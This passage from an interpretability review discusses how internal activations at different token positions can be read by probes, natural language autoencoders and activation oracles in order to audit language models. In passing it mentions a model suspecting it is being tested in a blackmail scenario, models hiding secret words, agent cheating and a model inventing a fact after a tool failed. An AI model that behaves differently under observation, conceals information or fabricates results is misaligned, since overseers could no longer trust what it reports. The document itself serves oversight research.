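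Sentence-level properties are harder to reconcile with the view that each meaning has one place. Pythia depended on commas for sentiment, and GPT-2 and DeepSeek took some facts from full stops, but Gemma hardly did. A defender of this view could instead claim only that, for a given model, layer and task, a few positions matter much more than the others. That claim is reasonable and testable, but it has to be tested each time because the position that matters can change with the text.

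### Reading arithmetic from dots

In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) show that the word at a position may reveal little about the vector there. They asked two large decoders, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, questions such as "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?" The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. In some runs, the researchers put meaningless filler, such as a row of dots or the numbers 1 to 5, between the question and the answer.

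The filler raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 54% to about 72% when the model had to add one recalled fact to a given number, and from 31% to 61% on systems of equations. When a question required two recalled facts, like the one about tungsten, accuracy rose only from 21% to 24%. Dots, numbers and letters in order worked about equally well, so the filler's content evidently mattered little.

Brauer and colleagues examined the filler vectors with the *logit lens*, which passes a vector from inside the model through its output step to show which vocabulary tokens the vector makes most likely. With ten dots, the first atomic number (74 for tungsten) was easiest to read at the first few dots and the second (6 for carbon) at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When DeepSeek answered wrongly, the two numbers were still readable but the sum was missing, which suggests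 that the model had recalled the numbers but failed to add them.

The researchers then tested whether the model used these vectors. They paired questions that had the same given number but different facts, and replaced one question's stored keys and values at the dots with the other's. With 100 dots, the other question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking of possible outputs, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time. When the questions involved two recalled facts, replacing only the dots where a number was readable produced most of the effect, and replacing the remaining dots produced almost none.

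This is good evidence for the modest version of locality, because the dots where a probe-like method could read a number were also the ones the model relied on. But nothing about a dot indicates that it holds the number 74. The location of an intermediate result also depended on which tokens followed the question. Without filler, DeepSeek worked through a system of equations at the answer position, and with filler it spread much the same steps over the dots.

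Researchers who label a vector by its word can make a similar mistake with ordinary text. They could easily call a feature that is active mostly at full stops a punctuation feature, when it may record that the preceding sentence was a complaint. The filler results, however, come from tasks with clear intermediate values. Brauer and colleagues recovered 82–94% of those values by giving a language model a list of the 50 strongest candidates. It is less clear what researchers should look for in a remark about a film.

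### Consequences for probing, erasing and counting

A model may hold information even if a probe or NLA finds none at one position. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. They chose 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as showing awareness if the NLA's description of any of them mentioned a test. In one test, which gives the model an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, this method detected awareness less often than the model stated it in writing.

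This is partly because the statement took up little of a response of several thousand tokens. If it filled 30 tokens out of 3,000, a random sample of 50 would miss it about 60% of the time. But the descriptions of tokens right next to the statement didn't mention a test either, so better sampling would not have solved the whole problem. The NLA's descriptions may have omitted the suspicion, or the model may have represented it mainly at other positions or layers.

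Erasing or editing information at one position may leave copies elsewhere. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the NLA's description of the line break that followed suggested that the model was planning to use "rabbit" as the rhyme. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, edited the rest to match, and converted both versions into vectors. Adding the difference between the vectors at the line break alone changed the rhyme as intended only about half the time.

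They suggest that the plan may be spread over several tokens, that it may matter most at another layer, or that the NLA may have rebuilt the vector imperfectly. Two results suggest that surviving copies of the plan in other tokens were not the main problem in Opus. With a strong enough edit, "rabbit" disappeared from the completions, so any copies elsewhere were too weak to bring it back. In a smaller model, Claude Haiku 3.5, replacing the line break's vector consistently produced "mouse" when the NLA worked at the layer where earlier research had found the plan. The choice of layer may therefore have been the bigger problem in Opus, although the two models could also differ.

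Counting features token by token can count one fact many times. Suppose a sparse autoencoder finds 20 active features at each token of a 300-token reply, for a total of 6,000 activations. If a feature for "this answer is wrong" is active at 200 of those tokens, the total includes that one mistake 200 times. A longer reply with the same mistake would have a higher total.

Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, average the token vectors in each turn of a conversation before applying an autoencoder, which gives one set of features per turn. In one example, Qwen-2.5-7B processed a conversation in which the assistant wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9. The strongest features of individual tokens were about digits and arithmetic, while the strongest feature of the average was about incorrect answers to number puzzles.

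Averaging makes a turn harder to identify from its features, because token features often preserve specific words. A language model that saw only the features picked the right turn from ten candidates 95% of the time with token features and 74% with averaged ones. But the same model chose the averaged features as the better full description of the turn in 77% of comparisons.

Redundancy also affects how much weight to give repeated findings. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a claim in an NLA description was more likely to be true if it also appeared in the descriptions of nearby tokens. This makes sense if the descriptions contain random errors, since those are unlikely to recur. But if the model misinterprets a sentence as praise and attention copies that error to ten tokens, all ten descriptions may mention praise. They would accurately reflect the model's error, so their agreement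 would not be independent evidence of what the sentence means.

### Which position should a tool read?

The choice of which token positions to inspect is becoming more important as researchers rely less on what models write. In Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. Lindsey expects problems with models to become harder to catch by reading their text, and therefore considers methods that inspect their internal activations more urgent.

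Describing every position in a long text with an NLA takes too much compute, so researchers have to choose which positions to describe. According to Torrielli and colleagues, earlier studies chose by convention. A study of unspoken mathematical reasoning used only the last position before the answer, and a study of cheating by AI agents used eight evenly spaced positions. Using the last position assumes that the model has gathered the relevant information there by the time it answers, while even spacing assumes that the information is present across enough positions for the sample to include at least one of them.

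Torrielli and colleagues tested these assumptions with 4.7 million descriptions. On three of their four datasets, between 1% and 30% of positions produced a description relevant to the threat under study. A simple classifier given only each token's place in the conversation, such as whether it belonged to the user's message or the reply, usually found these positions better than measures of attention or surprise did. Describing only the highest-ranked 5% of positions achieved about 96% of the success rate of describing them all. But the researchers trained the classifier on descriptions they had already judged for relevance, so an auditor facing a new kind of threat would not have one ready.

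Activation oracles answer questions about vectors instead of describing them, and they can read many positions at once. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (*Activation Oracles*, 2025) compared giving the oracle every vector in a prompt with giving it one vector from a position they expected to be informative. Using every vector worked better on all their tests except Taboo, in which a model hints at a secret word without saying it. On Taboo, using only the vector from the token that opens the assistant's turn worked better. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model Internals* (2026) gives the oracle the vectors from the last ten positions of the prompt.

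An oracle's answers are harder to interpret when it is given the whole sequence of vectors. The oracle may reconstruct the text from them and work out the answer itself, so a correct answer wouldn't be evidence that the original model had worked it out. For this reason, Karvonen and colleagues used mostly single vectors in their classification training. They also varied the position each vector came from, because oracles trained on only one position generalised poorly.

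Taboo provides a check for reconstruction. Torrielli and colleagues gave the same prompts to models with different secret words, none of which appeared in the prompts. At positions where the text was identical, the NLA named the model's own secret word 12–25% of the time and another model's word at most 2.8% of the time. The NLA could not have inferred the word from the text, so the word must have come from the vectors.

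Other tools have assumptions about position built into their training. The Jacobian lens, which reads concepts from a model's middle layers, is computed by averaging over many positions, all weighted equally. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions add enough noise to spoil this average. Their improved version sorts the vectors into clusters and learns a weight for each, which in practice mostly discards the clusters that give poor results.

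The best choice also depends on how many tokens the information spans. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave NLAs for Qwen3-8B averages over windows of different widths. In Taboo, the secret word was readable mainly at the start of the assistant's turn, so every increase in width made it harder to recover. In replies where Qwen invented a fact because a tool it needed was broken, the NLA was about equally likely to mention the invention at any token of the invented passage, so wider windows helped until they extended beyond the passage.

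A few random positions can be enough to identify properties of a whole document. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen to judge a writer's native language, a writer's age group, and a book's period. Qwen was usually more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of four to eight random positions than when it read the text itself. The NLA may have added some inferences, but the result suggests that vectors throughout a text can hold information that the model does not use when asked directly.

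An auditor who doesn't know what a model is hiding can't choose in advance the best number of tokens to read, because they don't know how many tokens the information spans. Karvonen and colleagues recommend reading the full sequence by default in such cases, even though this worked less well for finding a secret word.
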